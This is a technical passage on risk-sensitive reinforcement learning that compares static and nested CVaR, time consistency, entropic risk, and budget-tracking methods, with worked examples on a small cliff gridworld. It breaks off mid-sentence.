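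Yu and colleagues prove that CDPG reaches a stationary point, a policy where the gradient is close to zero, in a finite number of iterations. The CVaR isn't a convex function of w, so small changes could fail to improve this policy even though a more distant one is better. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out ending on the wrong path in the cliff gridworld. It applies to the CVaR computed from atoms, and a separate bound gives the number of atoms needed to bring this within a chosen error of the true value. With returns spanning 200, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound requires about 3.2 million atoms for an error of at most 5, which is the undiscounted gap between the two paths at α = 0.5. This is a worst case, and a small grid may need far fewer.

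The theorem assumes that episodes end in finite time, that the policy is a smooth function of its parameters, and that the probabilities of the atoms have bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes that α stays at least a fixed margin away from the cumulative probability at any atom, for every policy that the parameters can express.

This last condition can hold only if the VaR is at the same atom for every policy. The atoms' probabilities vary continuously with the policy, so the VaR cannot move from one atom to another without α equalling a cumulative probability on the way. On the three-by-three cliff at α = 0.1, the VaR is −90 for the short path and −60 for the safe one. A policy between them that goes right at the fork half of the time falls at least once in exactly 10% of episodes, so the condition fails there. Yu and colleagues suggest changing α slightly or moving the atoms,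 which restores the condition for that policy but makes it fail for another. The CVaR only has a kink at such a point, so the algorithm may well pass it without trouble, as it seems to have done in their test. But the theorem as stated doesn't cover a run that starts near the short path and ends on the safe one.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can apply the Bellman operator exactly. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead used a version that learns the distributions from sampled transitions.

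## What is proved about choosing actions by their tails

CDPG aims to optimise the CVaR of the whole episode's return, while Markov action selection applies CVaR separately in each state. A third approach, nested CVaR, can give different results from both. Different theorems apply to these approaches, and a method proved to optimise one objective can do badly on another.

### Static and nested CVaR

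Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

CVaR_α[Z^π], where Z^π is the return under π,

and that policy may use everything that has happened since the start.

Nested CVaR works one step at a time. It gives each state and action a single number D(x, a), defined by

D(x, a) = CVaR_α[ R + γ max over a′ of D(X′, a′) ]

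This is the equation behind Q-learning, with CVaR in place of the mean. The CVaR is taken only over the random reward R and next state X′, because D(X′, a′) already summarizes everything later in one number. Lim and Malik adapt the definition from a 2010 paper by Ruszczyński, who proved that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal under it. When γ is below 1, the equation also defines a contraction, so repeated updates converge to the optimal values.

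Static and nested CVaR can differ even when the return distribution is the same. Suppose that an agent loses 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise gets 0, and that α = 0.2. If a single draw decides the outcome, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of 0.04 at −10 and 0.16 at 0, so both measures give −2. Now suppose that the agent loses only if two draws in a row go badly, each with probability 0.2. The static CVaR is still −2. The nested CVaR of the second draw is −10, because its worst fifth is all losses. The first draw leads to the second with probability 0.2, so its nested CVaR is also −10, the same as if the loss were certain.

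The adversary in the definition of CVaR can multiply the probability of any complete episode by at most 1/α in the static version, which is 5 here. In the nested version, it can multiply probabilities by up to 5 at every step, and so by up to 25 over two steps.

Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. Let α = 0.1, and suppose the agent goes to state B or state C with equal probability. C always gives a return of 0.5, while B gives 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. B and C both have a nested value of 0.5, so the nested value at the start is also 0.5. The static CVaR is only 0.375, because the worst tenth of outcomes contains 0.025 of probability at 0 and 0.075 at 0.5. The static adversary can concentrate on the bad outcome in B. The nested adversary must respect the cap within B, which leaves B and C with equal values, so shifting probability between them does not lower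 the value further. Lim and Malik also find that nested CVaR can be too conservative in some problems and too optimistic in others.

The main argument for static CVaR is that its value can be interpreted without the model. At α = 0.1 it is the average return in the worst tenth of episodes, which anyone can estimate by running the policy many times. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, describes measures of the whole discounted return as somewhat easier to interpret than recursive ones, and Yu and colleagues chose static CVaR partly for this reason. Nested CVaR cannot be interpreted this way. *RA-PbRL* (2024), a paper on learning from people's preferences, constructs two policies with identical return distributions. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36, a difference that cannot be detected from returns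 alone. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, add that nested measures usually approximate the static ones quite poorly.

The argument for nested CVaR is that an agent can reassess risk at every step without contradicting its earlier assessments. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, interpret a nested value as the charge an agent would accept now instead of the uncertain costs ahead. A trader who assesses the same position every evening needs such a value each day, and the values must be consistent. If one position is sure to look at least as good as another tomorrow, and both cost the same until then, it should not look worse today. Unlike static CVaR, nested measures guarantee this.

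### When the best plan changes along the way

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which the agent's first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. There the agent can choose between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

With α = 0.1, the outcomes that pass through B are exactly the worst tenth as seen from the start. The CVaR is therefore the mean return at B, which is 0 for the safe choice and 0.7 for the gamble, so the best plan is to gamble. But once the agent is in B and applies α = 0.1 again, it considers only the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible. The gamble now has a CVaR of −2, so the agent abandons its plan and makes the safe choice.

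A decision problem is time-consistent if its original solution remains optimal when the problem is solved again after some random outcomes are known. Static CVaR is not time-consistent, as the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula shows. Once s is set to the VaR of the best plan, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below s. If it has already collected so much reward that it cannot end below s, its later choices do not affect the objective. If it is so far below s that it cannot reach it, every further point counts equally, so it should maximise its mean return. Caution helps only between these extremes. The best action can therefore depend on the reward collected so far, which is why some methods add a budget to the state.

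On the three-by-three cliff, the plan changes in this way if the agent must try the short path first. Here α = 0.5 and outcomes are costs, so lower is better. A fall costs 50, more than the 40 of a clean run, so an agent that falls is certain to end up in the worst half of outcomes. The best plan made in advance therefore minimises the mean cost after a fall, which means trying the short path again (mean 52.5) rather than taking the safe path (60). This plan has a CVaR cost of 65. An agent that recalculates after the fall with a fresh α = 0.5 finds a CVaR cost of 65 for the short path and 60 for the safe one, so it switches. Switching raises the CVaR cost of the whole episode to 68.

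The original grid, where the first attempt is voluntary, does not produce this conflict. The agent takes the safe path if α is below 0.625, so nothing random happens, and if α is above 0.625 it takes the short path and would choose it again after every fall. Solving this grid correctly therefore does not show that an agent can handle time inconsistency.

Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to restore consistency. The first is to keep to the original plan by changing α along the way. In their example, the agent would use α = 1 in B, because every outcome there belongs to the original worst tenth. The second is to use nested CVaR, so that the agent avoids the conflict by rejecting the gamble from the outset. Nested CVaR can also make the agent extremely cautious. When Gagne and Dayan add a few more transitions after B, with a very small chance of ending at −5, an agent using nested CVaR at α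 = 0.1 prefers a certain loss of 4.

Whether a policy is time-consistent also depends on the objective. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time-consistent if, at every stage, its remaining part is optimal given the history. For a given policy, and under an additional assumption, the paper constructs one-step risk measures that make that policy time-consistent. So the fact that a policy is time-consistent under some nested measure doesn't show that its user cares about that measure.

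### Markov action selection can miss both optima

Markov action selection keeps the whole distribution of the future return, as static CVaR requires, but chooses an action separately in each state, as nested CVaR does. Proposition 1 of Lim and Malik shows that in general it converges to neither optimum, even when the optimal policy is stationary and so needs no memory. Their proof consists of small examples with unspecified probabilities. The versions below use a probability of 0.3 for each bad draw, a guaranteed reward of 0.05, and α = 0.2.

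In the example about static CVaR, with probability 0.7 the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it gets nothing and moves to state X₂, where it has two actions. A₁ gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. A₂ always gives 0.05.

In X₂, the worst fifth of A₁'s outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0 and the rule selects A₂. The return from the start is then 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, so its CVaR is 0.05. If the agent always chose A₁, it would end with 0 only after two bad draws, which have probability 0.09. The worst fifth would then consist of 0 with probability 0.09 and 1 with probability 0.11, so the CVaR would be 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

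Markov action selection could express the better policy, which is to choose A₁ in X₂. It fails because it evaluates X₂ as if the episode began there. Two bad draws in a row are rare enough for the original α when measured from the start of the episode, but a single bad draw is not rare when measured from X₂.

Nested CVaR also chooses A₂ in this example, so Markov action selection reaches the nested optimum. It can miss that optimum when the choice moves to the start, where the agent either takes a guaranteed 0.05 or enters the process above with A₁ as the only action in X₂. The learned distribution for entering has a CVaR of 0.55, so Markov action selection enters. Nested CVaR gives X₂ a value of 0, and the agent reaches X₂ with probability 0.3, which is more than α. Entering is therefore also worth 0 under nested CVaR, and the nested optimum is to take the 0.05.

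The distributions in these examples are exact, so more data or more quantiles would not help. The same pattern occurs whenever the probability of one bad draw is above α, the probability of two in a row is below α by some margin, and the certain payment is small enough. Lim and Malik also propose a corrected rule that tracks a budget.

### The three-by-three cliff under each objective

Let V be the undiscounted nested cost of the short path from the start of the three-by-three cliff, with α above 0.2. The only random step is the move right from the fork. Falls make up a share q = 0.2/α of the worst fraction α of its outcomes.

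The first step costs 10. From the fork, a safe crossing costs 30 in total, and a fall costs 40 and returns the agent to the start. Therefore

V = 10 + (1 − q) × 30 + q × (40 + V)

and so V = (40 + 10q)/(1 − q).

Nested CVaR gives the same cost that a risk-neutral agent would calculate on a grid with slip probability q = 0.2/α. At α = 0.5, for example, it amounts to planning for the average on a grid where the agent slips 40% of the time. A risk-neutral agent changes paths at a slip probability of 2/7, as calculated earlier, so the nested agent switches when 0.2/α = 2/7, which is at α = 0.7.

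| Risk level α | Static cost, short path | Nested cost, short path | Cost, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 57.9 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.65 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 60 |
| 0.625 | 60 | 63.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 73.3 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 240 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 102.5 | infinite | 60 |

Static and nested CVaR can give very different costs, but they lead to different paths only when α is between 0.625 and 0.7. When α is 0.2 or less, every attempt to cross counts as a certain fall under nested CVaR, so the agent never reaches the goal by the short path, and that path's cost is infinite. With γ = 0.95, its cost is about 492, compared with 53 for the safe path. This difference doesn't affect the choice here because the safe path is only two steps longer, but it would with a longer detour. At α = 0.2, a static agent would accept a safe route that costs up to 102.5,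 while a nested agent without discounting would accept one of any length.

At α = 0.65, the static optimum is the short path and the nested optimum is the safe path. The earlier calculation showed that Markov action selection can settle on either path when α is between 0.625 and 0.7, depending on the agent's initial estimates. An agent on the safe path estimates that the CVaR cost from the fork is 51.5 for going right and 50 for going up. It misses the better policy because its estimate for going right assumes that it will be cautious afterwards.

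The range of α with two stable policies ends at exactly the nested threshold of 0.7 because, when the agent plans to be safe after a fall, no randomness remains after the slippery step. The CVaR of the full distribution then equals the nested CVaR. At α = 0.65, exact updates that start from a cost of zero everywhere lead to the short path, while updates that start from the true costs of the safe path never leave it.

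### Why entropic risk decomposes

Entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], avoids the conflict between static and nested risk when there is no discounting. The reason is that the exponential turns sums into products. Let Z′ be the return from the next state onwards, so that Z = R + Z′. Then

E[exp(βZ)] = E[ exp(βR) × exp(βZ′) ] = E[ exp(βR) × E[exp(βZ′) | X′] ]

The second equality holds because the later return depends on the past only through the next state X′. If ρ(X′) stands for the entropic risk of the return from X′, the inner mean is exp(βρ(X′)), and so

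ρ(x, a) = (1/β) log E[ exp(β(R + ρ(X′))) ]

The left side is the entropic risk of the whole remaining return, which is a static measure. The right side applies entropic risk to the next step only, as a nested measure does. Howard and Matheson used an equation of this kind in 1972.

Earlier rewards don't affect the choice either. If the agent has already collected c, the mean of the exponential becomes exp(βc) × E[exp(βZ′)]. The factor exp(βc) is positive and the same for every action, so it cannot change which one is best. CVaR instead uses the average shortfall E[(s − c − Z′)⁺], and c cannot be taken outside it, so the best action can depend on c. More generally, a static objective usually isn't the value function of a Markov decision process, because most risk measures lack a decomposition that fits the Bellman equation (Noguer i Alonso, 2026, *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*).

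In Gagne and Dayan's example with β = −1, the mean of exp(−return) in state B is 1 for the certain 0 and 1.07 for the gamble. Lower is better because β is negative, so the agent takes the certain 0. To compare the same options from the start, the agent multiplies both numbers by 0.1, the probability of reaching B, and adds 0.122 to each for the other outcome. The results are 0.222 and 0.229, so the agent still prefers the certain 0.

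### No other continuous measure works everywhere

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which statistics of the return an agent can optimise by working backwards and choosing, in each state, the action whose return distribution has the best value of the statistic. This is Markov action selection with exact distributions and any statistic in place of CVaR. They show that the procedure works in every problem only if the statistic has two properties.

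One is independence, which means that if distribution 1 is better than distribution 2, mixing each with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. The agent needs this because it chooses in each next state separately and then mixes the results according to the transition probabilities. The choice in state B shows that CVaR lacks this property. On their own, the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the certain 0 is better. When each is mixed with a 0.9 probability of getting 2, the certain 0 still has a CVaR of 0 but the gamble now has 0.7, so the gamble is better. VaR at the same level also reverses the order, because it stays at 0 for the certain 0 and rises from −2 to 1 for the gamble.

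The other property, translation, requires that adding the same reward to both distributions not reverse their order. Without it, the best action could depend on the reward already collected. CVaR has this property, since adding c to every return adds c to the CVaR, so it fails only because of the mixing.

The mean and entropic risk are the only continuous statistics with these properties, apart from rescaled versions that rank policies the same way. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous statistic with the independence property ranks distributions by the mean of some function f(Z). The translation property then requires that f(x + c) = a × f(x) + b, where a and b depend only on c. If f is smooth, its slope at x + c is always a times its slope at x. Only a constant or exponential slope satisfies this, so f is linear, which gives the mean, or exponential, which gives entropic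 risk.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting. "Continuous" means that a small change in the return distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, can change the statistic only slightly. VaR is not continuous in this sense, but its lack of independence rules it out anyway. The theorem concerns success in every problem, so a CVaR rule can still find the best policy in a particular one, such as the three-by-three cliff at α = 0.1. The theorem also does not exclude methods that add a budget to the state, because these solve a different, larger decision problem.

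Learning whole return distributions does not let an agent optimise any more statistics exactly in this way, since the mean and entropic risk need only one number per state and action. Distributions remain useful for evaluating a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues bound the error in the CVaR by HΔ/(2Nα) for N quantiles, episodes of H steps and returns within a range of width Δ. In a test on a chain of 70 states with 1,000 quantiles, the error grew with the square of the length, as the bound predicts, but was smaller than the bound by a constant factor. Using more quantiles therefore lets an agent measure a policy's CVaR more accurately, but does not remove the limit that the independence property places on finding the best policy.

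In mathematical finance, Kupper and Schachermayer had reached a similar conclusion in 2009. They proved that a time-consistent risk measure must be entropic if its initial value depends only on the distribution of the final outcome. Their theorem also assumes that an outcome certain to be zero has zero risk, that every possible loss has some risk, and that there are infinitely many periods. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that two periods are enough. They also show that nested CVaR is excluded by the requirement that risk depend only on the final distribution, which ignores when the uncertainty is resolved, as in the example with one draw or two. If the measure may take this timing into account, a family of nested measures qualifies, each built from ordinary one-step risk measures.

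### Discounting separates the two versions again

With a discount, the return is R + γZ′, and the exponential splits into exp(βR) × exp(βγZ′). The agent must therefore evaluate the next state with βγ instead of β, and the state at step t with βγᵗ. Because this risk parameter shrinks, the agent becomes less cautious as the episode goes on. With γ = 0.95, the parameter halves about every 14 steps.

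*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) cites a 1987 result by Chung and Sobel that the best policy for this objective needs only the current state and the time, but may not be stationary. On the three-by-three cliff, an agent with a sufficiently negative β would take the safe path at the start of an episode, but the short path if it reached the same fork late enough. Both choices follow its original plan as long as it keeps measuring time from the start of the episode. If it reset the parameter to β in each state, it would depart from that plan.

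The alternative is to keep β fixed at every step:

U(x, a) = r + γ × (1/β) log E[ exp(βU(X′)) ]

where r is the reward for a in x and U(X′) is the value of the best action in the next state. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, prove that this update is a contraction with factor γ, so it has a unique solution. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the fixed-β version always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. However, U is a nested measure, and it no longer equals the entropic risk of the discounted return. For a given policy and discount, Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that the gap shrinks at least in proportion to |β| as β approaches zero. The two versions are therefore close for mild risk aversion, but the result offers less reassurance for a strongly risk-averse agent.

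In the corresponding result for risk assessments over time, *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic risk is time-consistent if the degree of risk aversion stays constant. A static discounted objective meets this condition when all amounts are discounted to the start of the episode. The agent's risk aversion declines over time when it measures each future return from the current step.

### The trouble with β

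Although entropic risk is easy to optimise, its parameter β is hard to choose. A user can decide to care about the worst tenth of episodes without knowing anything else about the task, but has no comparable way to decide that β should be −0.01.

On the three-by-three cliff without discounting, the agent switches from the short path to the safe one at β ≈ −0.013. That number depends on the units of reward. If the penalties were 1 per step instead of 10 and 3 for a fall instead of 30, the problem would be the same but the switch would come at β ≈ −0.13. The CVaR threshold would stay at α = 0.625. Coherent risk measures such as CVaR are positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the returns by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. Entropic risk lacks this property. Marthe and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their 2025 paper, but note that reinforcement learning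 tasks often use normalised rewards, which reduces the problem.

For small β, entropic risk is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, which suggests interpreting β as a weight on variance. On the cliff, this approximation puts the switch between paths at β ≈ −0.019, almost 50% larger in magnitude than the true value, because it ignores the long tail of repeated falls. Below about −0.032, the entropic risk of the short path diverges to minus infinity, because each additional fall is five times less likely but multiplies the exponential by more than five.

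Marthe and colleagues observe that practitioners often prefer VaR or CVaR for these reasons, even though both are harder to optimise. They compute the optimal policies for all values of β and use them to approximate the best policy for CVaR, so the user only has to choose α.

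## Methods that track the reward already collected

The best action for static CVaR can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. A policy could use the whole history of the episode, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that a policy needs only one number in addition to the current state, and most later methods for static CVaR build on their result.

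### A search over targets and a budget

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula expresses CVaR as a maximum over s. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising over policies and over s, and two maximisations can always trade places:

max over π of CVaR_α[Z^π] = max over s of { s − (1/α) × min over π of E[(s − Z^π)⁺] }

The inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest mean shortfall below a fixed target s. The outer problem is to find the best target.

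Standard algorithms cannot solve the inner problem on the original states, because the shortfall depends on the total return. Bäuerle and Ott add a budget b to the state, which is the return the agent still needs from here to reach the target. It starts at s, and after each reward r it changes to

b ← (b − r) / γ

If the budget b is positive at the end, the agent missed its target. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy that depends only on the current state and the budget can do as well on the inner problem as any policy that uses the whole history. They work with costs, so their signs are reversed. Several newer papers track −b instead and call it the stock.

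The following example is an episode with one fall on the three-by-three cliff, without discounting. The target is −40, the return from taking the short path without falling.

| Move | Reward | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | −40 |
| up | −10 | −30 |
| right, with a fall | −40 | 10 |
| up | −10 | 20 |
| right | −10 | 30 |
| right | −10 | 40 |
| down to the goal | −10 | 50 |

The return is −90, which is 50 below the target. After the fall the budget is 10, so the agent would need a positive return to meet the target. Every reward on this grid is negative, so the agent is certain to miss it and should now maximise its mean return and try the short path again.

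With γ = 0.95, a clean run has a return of −37.1, and the budget goes from −37.1 to −28.5, −19.5, −10 and 0 during the run. Dividing by γ keeps the budget in the units of the current step, so at each point it equals the discounted return of the remaining steps.

### Choosing the target

The outer search can have more than one peak, even on this small grid. With a target of −60 or lower, the safe path never misses the target. With a target s between −60 and −40, the safe path misses it by s + 60. The short path misses it only when the agent falls, and its mean shortfall is 0.2 × (s + 102.5). The safe path is better for targets below about −49.4, and the short path is better for targets above that.

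At α = 0.65, the outer objective is −60 at a target of −60, drops to −65.7 at −49.4 and rises to −59.2 at −40. The best target is −40, so the agent takes the short path. At α = 0.5, the objective at the same three targets is −60, −70.6 and −65, so the best target is −60 and the agent takes the safe path. A search that only moves uphill would stop at whichever peak is closer to where it started.

Bäuerle and Ott warn that the outer problem is difficult for this reason, and that trying each target requires solving a whole decision problem. But the outer objective changes by at most (1 + α)/α for each unit of s, so a sufficiently fine grid of targets will come close to the best value. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that needs less computation. It alternates between finding the best policy for the current target and using the VaR of that policy as the next target. On the three-by-three cliff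 at α = 0.5, the procedure stays at a target of −40 if it starts there, even though the safe path is better.

The budget doesn't change the agent's behaviour on this grid, since the best policy takes the same path on every attempt. It does change the behaviour if a coin toss before the start gives the agent either a bonus of 20 or nothing. At α = 0.5 the best target is again −40. With the bonus, the agent starts the grid with a budget of −60 and is certain to meet its target if it takes the safe path. Without the bonus, the safe path would leave it 20 short of the target and the short path leaves it 12.5 short on average, so it takes the short path. The CVaR of this plan is −52.5, compared with −60 for always taking the safe path and −61 for always taking the short one.

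Bäuerle and Ott give the example of a gambler who starts with 5 units, plays five games and wins each with probability 0.8. At α ≈ 0.88, the best plan is to bet everything every time, which ends with either 0 or 160 units. At α = 0.025, the best plan is never to bet. At α ≈ 0.51, the best plan lies in between, and the worst 51% of its outcomes average about 12.3 units, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for betting everything every time.

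A user could also choose the target directly instead of α. This removes the outer search and makes the plan time-consistent, because after every step the agent faces the same kind of problem with an updated budget. Bäuerle and Ott offer this as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR. But the user must know which returns are realistic in the task.

### Tracking a threshold with one distribution per action

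Lim and Malik object to learning directly on the extended states because the budget can take many values, and an agent might have to experience the same transition again under each of them. They instead keep the tables or networks of ordinary distributional reinforcement learning, with one return distribution Z(x, a) for each state and action, and use the budget, which they call a threshold, only to choose actions.

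At the start of an episode, the agent picks the action with the best CVaR and sets the threshold b to the VaR of that action's return. After each reward, it updates b with the budget rule and then picks the action with the smallest mean shortfall, E[(b − Z(x, a))⁺]. With N learned quantiles θᵢ, this is the average of (b − θᵢ)⁺. Training works as in QR-DQN, except that the next action in the target is also the one with the smallest mean shortfall, so each stored transition includes the threshold at the time.

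This is not exact in general. The distribution Z(x, a) describes the return after action a, which depends on the agent's later choices, so the agent needs a separate distribution for each budget unless the best policy ignores the budget. Lim and Malik prove that if there is a unique optimal policy of this kind, and the agent has learned that policy's return distributions, the rule follows the policy at every step. They also prove that training leaves these distributions unchanged at the actions the policy takes, if training uses only thresholds that the optimal policy would encounter. Under a stronger condition, this holds for all actions.

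It is not known whether training reaches these distributions from other starting estimates. Lim and Malik report that it did on simple problems, including some whose best policy is not stationary. However, the thresholds come from the agent's current estimates, which can cause trouble on the three-by-three cliff.

Suppose α = 0.5 and the current estimates are for an agent that always takes the short path. The VaR at the start is −40, so the threshold at the fork is −30. The mean shortfall is then 12.5 for going right and 20 for going up, so the agent goes right and its estimates don't change. If the estimates are instead for the safe path, the threshold at the fork is −50, going up has no shortfall, and the agent stays on the safe path. Both outcomes are stable for every α between 0.2 and 1, while Markov action selection is ambiguous only between 0.625 and 0.7. Comparing CVaRs in the first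 state doesn't help, because the paths split one step later.

Lim and Malik's rule therefore solves their counterexample to Markov action selection when the initial estimates are suitable, but it can also stop at a suboptimal local maximum of the outer search. This calculation assumes exact updates. Noise and exploration might move an agent off the wrong path, but the proofs don't guarantee this.

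### Which statistics the budget makes possible

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) store a separate return distribution for each combination of state and stock. The stock c is the budget with its sign reversed, so c plus the future return is the amount by which the agent will end above its target. They score the distribution of this sum with a statistic K.

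Each round of value iteration goes through every state and stock. For each action, it computes the distribution of the stock plus the reward plus γ times the next return. It then stores the return distribution of the action with the highest K. For CVaR, K is the mean of min(x, 0), which is the negative of the mean shortfall. The agent searches over initial stocks afterwards.

The method depends on three conditions:

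- **Indifference to mixtures.** If one collection of return distributions scores at least as well as another at every state and stock, it must still do so after both are mixed over states and stocks with the same probabilities.
- **Indifference to γ.** Multiplying two returns by γ must not reverse their order. The agent compares returns in the units of the current step, which differ from those of the first step by a power of γ.
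- **Lipschitz continuity.** K may change by at most a constant L times the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Only discounted problems without a fixed end need this.

CVaR violates the first condition for the same reason that it lacks the independence property of Marthe and colleagues. The mean shortfall satisfies that condition because it is a mean, and the outer search then recovers the CVaR. Any statistic of the form E[f(x)] satisfies it too, so the choice of f determines where the method has a guarantee.

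| Objective | f(x), where x is the return minus the target | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | x | all problems |
| CVaR, with a search over targets | min(x, 0) | all problems |
| Small mean distance from the target | minus the absolute value of x | all problems |
| Small mean squared distance from the target | −x² | fixed number of steps |
| Probability of beating the target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | fixed number of steps |
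| Probability of beating the target by a margin m | 1 if x > m, otherwise 0 | fixed number of steps, no discount |

If the number of steps is fixed, the method is exact after that many rounds. Otherwise, its error after n rounds is at most Lγⁿ times a distance that depends on the initial guess.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are necessary. If K violates either, there is a problem in which an agent that acts greedily on the optimal distributions does worse than the optimum. They leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, but show that some extra condition is. In their example, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and end the episode, and the goal is to maximise the probability of a positive return. Taking the reward later also guarantees a positive return, so waiting one more step always looks as good as taking the reward now,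 and an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never takes it.

Marthe and colleagues found that without a stock, only the mean and entropic risk could be optimised exactly. With a stock, any E[f(x)] can be optimised exactly if the number of steps is fixed and there is no discount. The translation property is no longer needed, because K is applied to a total that includes the reward collected earlier. Entropic risk, however, is not indifferent to γ, which is another way to describe the problem that its risk parameter shrinks over an episode.

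Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, allow almost any objective by defining the state as the joint distribution of the agent's position and the reward collected so far, as seen from the start of the episode. The policy determines how this distribution changes from step to step, so the planning problem is deterministic. A function H scores the distribution at the end. H only has to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of distributions. CVaR can serve as H directly, so the method does not need to search over targets.

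The optimal policy still depends only on the time, the current position and the reward so far, although it may have to choose actions at random. Finding it is much harder, because the planner must consider a continuous space of distributions. With 8 cells and 20 possible reward totals, each state of the new problem is a list of 160 probabilities.

Bäuerle and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong in episodes that never end. There is a single state, the agent chooses a reward of 0 or ½ at each step, and γ = ½, so its choices are the binary digits of the return, which can be any number from 0 to 1. If the objective is to hit √2/2 exactly, the agent must follow an infinite sequence of digits that never settles into a repeating pattern, which no stationary policy can do. If H is Lipschitz continuous, however, an optimal policy exists, and the best values for finite episodes approach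 its value as the episodes get longer.

### Spreading the signal over the episode

Bäuerle and Ott's inner problem gives the agent no reward until the end, when it receives minus the shortfall. In the episode in the table above, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −50. An agent that learns by trial and error must work out that the fall caused the final penalty. If the episode has no fixed end, the agent never receives the final reward.

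Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out a related problem with the update. Since there are no rewards along the way, each round replaces a value with γ times the value of what comes next:

v(x, z) ← γ × max over a of E[ v(X′, (r + z)/γ) ]

where z is the stock. If every value starts at zero, every value stays at zero. If the initial values are no larger than some bound, they are at most γⁿ times that bound after n rounds. Zero is therefore the only bounded solution, and it contains no information about which action is better.

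The correct solution avoids this because it is unbounded. The shortfall grows one for one with the budget, and the budget is divided by γ at each step, which offsets the multiplication by γ. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence proof is sound because it considers only functions that give zero shortfall when the budget is low enough, never rise faster than the budget, and rise exactly as fast once the budget is positive. Their iteration also starts from one of these functions. Muni and colleagues object that it is unclear how to impose the same restrictions on Q-learning or a neural network.

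Their solution gives the agent a reward at every step:

r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋

where x₋ is the amount by which x is below zero, and zero if it isn't. In terms of the budget, z₋ is the shortfall if the episode ended now, so r̃ is the reduction in that shortfall caused by the latest reward. In the episode with one fall, r̃ is 0 for the first move and −10 for each of the other five. The −40 of the fall counts as only −10 because the agent still had 30 points to spare.

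Whether a gain counts also depends on the reward already collected. In an example by Muni and colleagues with γ = 0.5, the agent starts with a stock of 0 and receives rewards of 1, −3 and 1. The first reward counts as 0 because the agent has already met its target. By the next step, that reward is worth 2 in current units, so the loss of 3 counts as −1. The last reward counts as the full 1 because the agent is now below the target.

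The new rewards don't change which policy is best. Since (r + z)₋ equals γ times the next z₋, the discounted sum telescopes to the initial z₋ minus the final shortfall, and the initial z₋ is the same for every policy.

Their total is also bounded, by r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The update with r̃ is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions, because r̃ cancels in the difference between two sets of values for the same action. It therefore converges from any bounded start, including zero. Muni and colleagues also prove that the values are constant once the stock is more than r_max/(1 − γ) away from zero, because the agent is then certain either to meet its target or to miss it. The method therefore needs to cover only a limited range of stock levels.

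Within that range the stock is still continuous, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. When no reward is positive, always rounding down gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding up gives an upper bound. Each is within

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the true value. For the three-by-three cliff with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, this is 190Δ. An error of at most 5 would need a spacing of about 0.026, or roughly 61,000 stock values per state. The corresponding guarantee for CDPG required about 3.2 million atoms. Both figures are worst cases, but here the user can run the two versions and see how far apart they are. The policy from the lower version has a true CVaR at least as high as its computed lower bound.

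With Muni and colleagues' method, an agent also does not have to repeat each experience at many budgets. The next stock can be calculated from the reward with simple arithmetic, so their Q-learning algorithm updates the values for every stock in the grid at once after a single transition. It converges if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. One run provides policies for all values of α, because α is used only in the search over initial stocks. Muni and colleagues tested the method only with tables, although the theory does not require them.

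### The route through changing risk levels

A rival approach tracks a risk level instead of a budget. It starts from the adversary who may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. At each step the adversary multiplies the probability of every possible next state x′ by a factor ξ(x′), and the risk level in that state becomes ξ(x′) × α. Pflug and Pichler (2016) proved that, for a given policy,

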